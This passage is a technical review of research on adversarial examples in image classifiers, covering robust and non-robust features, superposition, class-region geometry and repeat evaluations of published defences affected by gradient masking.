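Ilyas and colleagues first adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with an L_2 budget of 0.5. The network's features are the inputs to its last layer, which is a linear classifier. For each training image x, the team picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its features matched those of x as closely as possible, and gave the result the label of x. What remains of the starting image is unrelated to that label, so learning those remnants does not help a new network predict it.

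As a control, they built another training set in the same way from the features of an ordinary ResNet-50. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, unmodified | Under attack, L_2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L_2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
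| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network's features | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network's features | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robustified" images produced a partly robust network without any attacks during training. Under stronger attacks at the budget of 0.25, with up to 2,500 steps, the network's accuracy levelled off at about 48%. This is a counterexample to any claim that gradient descent or a particular architecture produces fragile networks regardless of the data. However, the method still depends on adversarial training, which supplied the features.

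The network trained on robustified images is also much less robust than the original robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with L_∞ attacks. When every pixel value could change by up to 3 levels, the network trained on robustified images was right 42.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. At 8 levels its accuracy was 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found only limited robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

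Crawford and colleagues argue that the new network went back to using non-robust features. When they rebuilt the images again using the new network's features, the results looked like those from an ordinary network. They propose that a robust feature can itself consist of many fragile ones, so a network can pick up the fragile parts from images meant to contain only robust features. If so, no choice of training images guarantees which features a network will use.

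### Images relabelled with the wrong class

Ilyas and colleagues also built two training sets in which almost every label looks wrong. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 image. For one set they chose it at random, and for the other they followed a fixed rule, such as taking the next class in the list, so that birds were labelled "cat" and cats "deer". They then used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, with an L_2 length of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary ResNet-50 assign the image to its target class, and they gave the perturbed image that label. People can hardly tell the perturbed images from the originals.

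A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images after random relabelling and 43.7% after fixed relabelling. Guessing would give 10%. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, which they grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs and insects. Accuracy was then 87.9% after random relabelling and 64.4% after fixed relabelling, compared with 96.6% for training on the original images.

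The result of the fixed rule is especially surprising because a person who had learned from these pictures would call every bird a "cat" and every cat a "deer", and would get almost every test image wrong. A network can label a real cat correctly only if it has learned, from the perturbations added to the birds, something that unmodified photographs of cats also contain. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary can't explain this, since perturbations in directions where photographs hardly vary wouldn't help the network classify new photographs.

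The journal *Distill* invited comments on the experiments and published six, with replies. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently reimplemented the relabelling experiment and reproduced its result. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. They used the same ResNet-50 architecture and the same small images, so their figures don't show whether much larger networks learn these patterns too.

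Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features explain part of the accuracy after random relabelling. Suppose that a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random labels are initially uncorrelated with this feature, but the attack shifts it slightly towards the target class in every image, and a network can learn from the resulting weak but correct correlation. Under fixed relabelling, a dog labelled "cat" still has a value of −0.9, so a network that learns from the feature learns the wrong association. A linear classifier that used only ten provably robust features scored 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.8%, which is below chance, after fixed relabelling. Since nonlinear robust features could account for more of the 63.3% accuracy after random relabelling, the 43.7% after fixed relabelling is better evidence for non-robust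 features.

Networks trained under the fixed rule also learn from the visible objects in the pictures, and whether these or the perturbations have more influence evidently depends on the attack. Nakkiran counted how often his network gave the true class of a test image and how often it gave the next class in the list, the answer that the visible objects would suggest. With an L_2 budget of 2.5, the shares were 33.2% and 27.3%. With an L_∞ budget of 8 levels, they were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible objects had more influence than the perturbations. The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), report in *Discussion and Author Responses* that non-robust features had more influence in their own data.

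*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) suggests why a network might neglect visible evidence. It proves that, for artificial data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones, ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Non-robust features offer a simple explanation. If two networks rely on the same faint pattern because it predicts the class in the data, a perturbation that reverses the pattern can fool both, even if their architectures or training samples differ.

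Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the images relabelled under the fixed rule, which had been perturbed using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images, measured by accuracy on unmodified photographs, were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained ordinarily. However, five architectures are a small sample, and the same correlation could arise if some of them process images more like a ResNet-50 does.

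### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that fool one network without using any pattern that others recognise. He trained a target network f on CIFAR-10, along with ten more networks of the same type from different random starting weights. For each image he searched for a perturbation that minimises

loss(f(x + δ), target class) + average over the ten networks of loss(f_i(x + δ), true class)

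The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other networks' answers correct. With an L_∞ budget of 8 levels, the method fooled f on 98.6% of images, but the perturbed images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary projected gradient descent, this transfer rate was 52.1%.

He then repeated the fixed relabelling with these perturbations. The new network gave the true class for only 2.5% of the unmodified test images and the next class in the list for 75.9%. It had learned to assign the wrong labels to the visible objects and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this with accuracies of 7.8% after fixed relabelling and 11.3% after random relabelling.

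Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1) with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, was robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images. Once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image. To fit a wrong label, the network has to change its answer within a very short distance of correctly labelled images, which makes it fragile.

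Engstrom and colleagues replied that useful non-robust features exist and that attacks exploit them, so removing every flaw of the kind Nakkiran found would still leave networks vulnerable. They said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to these features, or to the data alone. The experiments support this narrower claim. Reversing a useful non-robust feature is sufficient to produce an adversarial example, but Nakkiran's results prove that it isn't necessary. Other mechanisms can also be sufficient, such as superposition, the overlap of features inside a network, which Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) study in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

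Crawford and colleagues tried to determine how often ordinary attacks use each weakness. For each network under attack, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured how far each successful adversarial example moved the average output of these four, as a fraction of the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 0 means the attack exploited a peculiarity of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. A value near 1 means the other networks also responded as if the class had changed.

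The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a value below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly.

| L_∞ budget, in levels | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
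| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 | – | – | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks on an ordinary network mostly found bugs, which affect only that network, while attacks at the usual budget of 8 levels almost always affected the other networks too. Bugs still exist at that budget, since Nakkiran's method found them for nearly every image, but ordinary attacks rarely find them because the gradient leads to patterns the networks share.

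Sharpness-aware minimisation raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, and bugs made up a much smaller share of the attacks that still succeeded. It did not make the shared patterns harder to manipulate. Perturbations with an average L_2 length of 0.38 were enough with or without it, whereas adversarially trained networks required 1.61. This is good evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct, since a change in training reduced one but not the other. The labels "bug" and "feature" are less certain, because networks with the same architecture and training data could share a blind spot that has no predictive value for photographs, and the measure would count it as a feature of the data.

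### Learning from a network's mistakes

High accuracy after training on wrong labels does not by itself prove that a network has learned imperceptible patterns. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, after which it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He then took the 18,768 of the 50,000 training images that it misclassified and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

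Wallace used a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy to label pictures of clothing as digits, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels recognised 91.0% of real digits. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on information about the network that produced them, as in distillation, a technique for training one network to imitate another. He regards the relabelling experiment as a special case of this.

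Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because a network can only gain accuracy from another's labels if those labels reflect useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbed images match the target network's answers just as well, yet a new network learns nothing useful from the perturbations. This is a strong argument against the idea that a new network could learn useful features from any images labelled by another network. Still, some of the features in Wallace's experiment may be easy to see. For example, if the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the new one may learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true in CIFAR-10. The fixed relabelling rules out most such cues, because it includes every image and gives all images of one class the same wrong label.

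Another experiment raised in the *Distill* discussion used correct labels and no first network. Researchers filtered ImageNet photographs so that only the finest detail remained. The filtered images look plain grey to people, but networks trained and tested on them reached 50% accuracy among 1,000 classes. Photographs therefore contain predictive patterns that people hardly notice, although this experiment does not measure how easily an attacker could reverse those patterns.

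### Other training objectives and other data

Li and colleagues examined whether non-robust features are useful when a network learns without labels. They compared ordinary training with three label-free methods: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They applied each method to CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from the features of either a robust or an ordinary network. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural photographs.

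With robust features, this ratio was at least 0.79 for every method, but with non-robust features it was 0.43 for contrastive learning and 0.31 for the worst of the four methods. Adversarial examples made for a network trained with one method also rarely fooled networks trained with another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training and are not truly useful. However, a method that trains without labels mainly has to model whatever dominates the pixels, so it may miss a faint pattern that predicts the class. Their results show limits on how widely non-robust features are useful, but don't contradict the finding that classifiers trained with labels benefit from them.

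The usefulness of fragile features also depends on the task. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, studied small networks that learn to recognise a single class and reject everything else. These networks learned fragile features, such as texture, that did not always help with the task. Fragility that comes from unhelpful features is a by-product of training that brings no gain in accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the opposite case for medicine. It also finds that, on images of organs, the pixels that most affect a robust network's predictions follow the anatomy more closely than those that most affect a non-robust network's.

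Ilyas and colleagues recount an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much networks rely on an object's texture and how much on its shape. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of the ImageNet training data without texture information and observed better results on certain corruptions. But texture is not the same as a non-robust feature, because anyone can see a texture such as an animal's fur, and a small change to each pixel need not hide it. A network that relies less on texture may therefore handle corrupted photographs better and still have no protection against an attacker.

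## Measurements of what networks represent

The relabelling experiments show that classifiers learn faint patterns from photographs, but they don't explain how a network stores those patterns or why changing them slightly has such a large effect. To find out why, researchers have studied the layers inside a network and the full range of images it assigns to a class. A property they find this way is a cause of fragility only if changing it also changes robustness.

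### Features that share dimensions

A layer outputs a list of numbers, which define a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in this space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap.

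The simplest example has three features in two dimensions. Let their directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ have length 1 and lie at 120 degrees to one another, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. Later layers can read off the first feature by taking the dot product with v₁:

reading of feature 1 = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

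Lowering feature 2 or feature 3 therefore raises the reading of feature 1. Suppose feature 1 is fur, and the network outputs "fur" when the reading exceeds 0.5. An image has a fur strength of 0.4 and a strength of 0 for the other two features. If an attacker lowers each of those two by slightly more than 0.1, the reading rises above 0.5, although the image contains no more fur than before.

The overlap helps the attacker only a little here, since the best combination of changes raises the reading 1.22 times as much as a change of the same length to fur alone. More crowded layers are easier to exploit. If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the dot product of two feature directions is typically about 0.2 in size. Shifting the feature being read by 0.01 moves the reading by only 0.01, but shifting each of the other 99 by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with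 that feature, can move the reading by 0.15 or more. The small changes add up, as they do across the pixels in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier. Ordinary images cause less interference because most features are absent from any one image.

### Experiments on toy networks

The link between superposition and adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained a toy network to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct the list. The network stored more features when each one was rarer in the data. Elhage and colleagues calculated the most damaging perturbation for each feature from its overlaps with the others. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

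Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples. One is a theoretical argument that superposition would explain the known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they slightly change many unrelated features that overlap with the target. The other three are experiments, two on toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units.

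In one experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks and varied how often each feature occurred, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with superposition but dipped sharply when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. In their other toy experiment, they trained the networks partly on adversarial inputs, and the number of features per dimension fell. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in ordinary networks as in robust ones. Many of the robust networks also withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

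The first of these experiments is harder to interpret because changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack. Stevinson and colleagues used a cleaner design in the ICML 2026 version of their paper. Each input consists of blocks of numbers, one block per class, and the true class is the one whose block has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then scores each class. Anyone can recompute the true class after a perturbation, so a perturbation counts as adversarial only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the true class.

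Overlap does not always cause errors in this task. With three classes at 120 degrees, each score equals 1.5 times the class's own strength minus half the total strength, so the strongest class always scores highest. With four classes in two dimensions, overlap can cause errors. Suppose classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 lie at right angles to them and opposite each other. The score of class 1 is then a₁ − a₃. If the strengths are 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0, the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising a₃ to 0.11 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.39, below class 2's score of 0.4, so the network predicts class 2 even though class 1 is still the strongest.

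Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective perturbation for turning class j into class k. It changes each input value i in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_k − w_j)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the layer stores that value and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations from projected gradient descent pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 (1 would be a perfect match). But in a linear network this direction is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack could hardly have found anything else.

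The experiments that vary the amount of compression are more informative. In these, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when there were as many dimensions as classes, but accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.2 fell steeply when there were more classes than dimensions.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
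| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, but that can't explain most of the drop, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%. The experimenters changed the crowding directly, and robustness changed with it. This is good evidence that superposition can cause fragility.

The same theory explains why an attack on one network may work on another. The best perturbation depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the directions rotate together. Two networks that arrange the classes the same way therefore have the same weak points. Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and tested attacks across all 45 pairs. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred.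 When inputs from different classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. This explanation is compatible with transfer through shared non-robust features, since in both accounts the networks acquire the same weakness from the same data.

An independent group has reproduced the main toy results: attacks exploit overlaps, networks without superposition are more robust, and correlated inputs help attacks transfer. The replication did not extend to image classifiers.

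### Superposition in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot set the amount of superposition in a real network. For their fourth line of evidence, they took versions of ResNet-18 adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might also make activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap less.

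They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activates. In the last stage of ResNet-18, ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. This fits the idea that an attack slightly changes many features at once. However, images altered by the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so not all adversarial examples activate many more entries in that stage.

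Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in one layer of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. They trained the models with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores of CIFAR-10. They then examined how each successful attack shifted the scores of the eight classes other than the true class and the class predicted after the attack. The average correlation between these shifts and those predicted from the overlaps was 0.89 with two dimensions and only 0.16 with ten. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because when all ten scores are weighted sums of the same two numbers, a push from one class towards another largely determines how the other scores change.

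A better test of cause and effect is whether widening the layer makes the network more robust. The table gives results for attacks that change each pixel value by up to 2 levels. The last column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

| Dimensions | Average overlap of class directions | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy under attack | Share still correct |
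|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that fragility is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. But the figures are also evidence against overlap in the last layer as the main cause. Cutting that overlap to a fifth added only 2.3 points of accuracy under attack, and a smaller share of the correct answers survived the attack. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, since widening the last one doesn't remove it. The paper claims only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

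Adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many neurons a network would need to store its features without interference, based on how evenly activity spreads over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. This number of effective features can increase under adversarial training even as robustness improves.

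Both findings could be right if the effect depends on how much spare capacity the network has. A large network on an easy task has plenty, so adversarial training may lead it to add features, for example by replacing one fragile cue for a class with several robust ones. A small network on a hard task has none, so it may have to give up some features to protect the others. Gorton and Lewis tested networks of the second kind, with five features per hidden unit in the toy experiments and a fairly small architecture for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Varying network width and task difficulty separately would test this explanation, but whether or not it holds, the number of features alone is a poor guide to robustness.

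### The range of images assigned to a class

One can study what a network represents by finding which images it accepts as, say, a cat, without looking inside the network. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, until the probability exceeds 0.9. They then repeat the search from new noise.

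They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. The covariance matrix of the samples has an eigenvalue λ for each of its main directions, equal to the variance in that direction. The participation ratio is

participation ratio = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the ratio is close to the number of those directions.

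For an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, each class region had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072. Real photographs of a class have a ratio of about 10. A second method, which uses distances between neighbouring samples, gives them a dimension of about 20. On ImageNet, the regions of a ResNet-50 had ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found similar results for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, even when the caption was a string of random letters. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, they conclude that networks assign exponentially many images with high confidence to classes in which no person would place them.

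People also recognise objects in noisy pictures, so a fair comparison with everything a network accepts might include noisy photographs as well as clean ones. Adding independent noise with as much total variance as the photographs themselves would raise their participation ratio from 10 to only about 40.

The way the samples are produced is a more serious problem. Uniform noise varies equally in every pixel value, so its participation ratio is about 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change makes it confidently classify noise as "cat", the search stops almost immediately and the samples are still nearly pure noise, so their ratio must also be close to 3,072. An ordinary network's high ratio therefore results largely from its fragility on noise.

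### Distance to a class region

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of the space, so that any image lies close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions and has its centre at a random point of the unit cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

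where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole of this difference remains. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid covers a distance of about R.

With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. When d equals D and the radii lie between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50. The formula gives only 11 for this case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which underestimates the effect of the short radii.

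A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation of 8 levels in every pixel value has a length of only 1.7. The ellipsoid therefore explains why a class region might be closer than expected, but not why it lies within the usual perturbation budget. High dimension alone doesn't make the region close either. By the same formula, an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions but has radii of 1 is still at a squared distance of about 470.

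Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, as estimated with AutoAttack, ranged from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had class regions with lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Searches that started from random noise also had to go further to reach those regions. The squared distance rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances were slightly shorter when the searches started from photographs, but the order of the networks was much the same. In the few regions with the lowest ratios, such as a deer region with a ratio of 80, some samples looked like the right animal to a person.

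The relationship is loose at the upper end. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so by this measure a region can fill almost the whole space even in a network that resists many attacks. The threshold of 0.9 also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are typically only 60 to 70% confident. A robust network's region therefore excludes most of the photographs the network classifies correctly, and reaching that region from noise takes an unusually strong signal. This difference in confidence may explain part of the correlation.

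### Decision boundaries near real images

A decision boundary is the surface where a network's answer changes from one class to another. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples occupy small, isolated pockets. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that crossed the boundary, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions.

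They compared two architectures, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an L_2 budget of 0.5. In the ordinary network for which they give detailed figures, a perturbation of length 0.5 or less along any of the first ten directions was enough to change the predicted class of every image. In the corresponding robust network, most images kept their predicted class under a perturbation of that length, even in the most damaging direction. The distance to the class boundary grew slowly and smoothly as the number of directions increased, and it was usually similar along random directions between the 50. So adversarial examples fill broad, connected parts of the space around an image.

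A few flat boundaries could not produce this pattern. A path at right angles to the shortest route from the image to a flat boundary runs parallel to that boundary and never meets it. Nine rival classes with flat boundaries could therefore account for at most nine directions, but Paiton and colleagues found 50, so the boundaries must bend. They measured bending both towards and away from the image, and found that adversarial training made the boundaries flatter. The bending is further evidence against the strictest version of the linear account.

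Training method affected distance and curvature far more than architecture or accuracy did. Since the architecture stayed the same in these comparisons, training must have caused the difference in geometry. But distance to the boundary is a measure of robustness, so it cannot explain robustness. Curvature is a separate property, but Paiton and colleagues did not vary it independently of training, so their results do not show whether it affects robustness. The 50 directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 available, so the results also do not show that class regions lie close to an image in nearly every direction.

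### Dimension as a cause of fragility

Salvatore and colleagues believe that high-dimensional class regions are the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. But in the strict mathematical sense, the regions of robust and fragile networks have the same dimension, because a network that gives an image a 0.95 probability of belonging to a class also gives a probability above 0.9 to every image close enough to it, in all 3,072 directions. Participation ratios can still differ because they measure how evenly the samples spread. However, the ratio and the distance come from the same searches. A network that changes its answer easily will produce both a high ratio and a short distance, so high dimension may be another description of fragility rather than its cause.

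The comparison of 18 networks doesn't show which of these readings is correct, because nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional regions, and they differed in architecture, training data and training method. Researchers could penalise high participation ratios during training, without using adversarial examples, and then measure robust accuracy under strong attacks. If robustness rose with no loss of confidence on ordinary photographs, that would be good evidence that dimension is a cause. The case would be much weaker if the ratio fell and the network remained easy to fool.

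## Repeat tests of published robustness scores

Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 networks can be no more reliable than its robust accuracies, which were measured with attacks. No attack can try every admissible perturbation. With a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows up to about 10^3,780 versions of one image. An attack tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

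An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those 90, its robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a second attack fools it on 10 of the remaining 50, the bound falls to 40%, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

### How projected gradient descent searches

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues also used for adversarial training. With an L_∞ budget of ε, one step of the attack is

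new δ = clip( δ + α × sign(g) )

g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image, sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, and α is the step size. The clip function moves any value outside the range from −ε to +ε to the nearer end. The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats this step, recomputing g each time.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) perturb each training image in ten steps of 2 levels and limit the total change in any pixel value to 8 levels. If a pixel value starts 3 levels above its original and its gradient is always positive, it moves to +5, then +7, then +9, which clipping reduces to +8.

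The search can miss adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so extra steps don't make up for a badly chosen size.

The choice of loss can do more damage. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Its gradient is

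−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + the sum of p_i ∇z_i over the other classes i

where z_i is the score of class i before the network converts scores into probabilities, and ∇z_i is the gradient of that score. When p_y is very close to 1, all the terms almost vanish. Now multiply every score by 100. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers and its robustness don't change. But if two classes had scores of 2 and 0, the probability of the wrong class drops from 12% to about 10^-87, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack on its cross-entropy loss left 79.67% accuracy, hardly less than the 81.30% on unperturbed images, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

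### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a property of the model makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Changing a value from 100 to 101 has no effect, because both become 96. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point. But changing the value from 100 to 105 raises the rounded value from 96 to 112. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can push nearly every value across its nearest rounding boundary, so the later layers receive changes of 16 levels, twice the budget.

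In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner deal with such layers by keeping the rounding when they compute the network's output but ignoring it when they compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough. For defences that change the image at random before classifying it, they average the gradient over many random draws.

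Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued, without proof, that their method worked against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The table gives four examples.

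| Defence | Data | Published accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Moving each image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from patches of clean ones, and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

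The coarse coding in the first row works much like rounding. On a ten-level scale, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% in the same comparison, so adding the coding made the network less robust. The developers had trained against an attack that the coding weakened, so the network did not learn to resist a stronger one.

In their own results, adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack with full knowledge reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything that a less informed one can, so the direct attack must have missed adversarial examples. Other signs of this problem are that a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps, that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed, or that an attack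 allowed to change the image by any amount still fails on some images.

The two remaining defences held up. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training scored 47%. The developers of the other defence, a variant of adversarial training, had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only about 16%, at a smaller perturbation budget.

### Adaptive attacks

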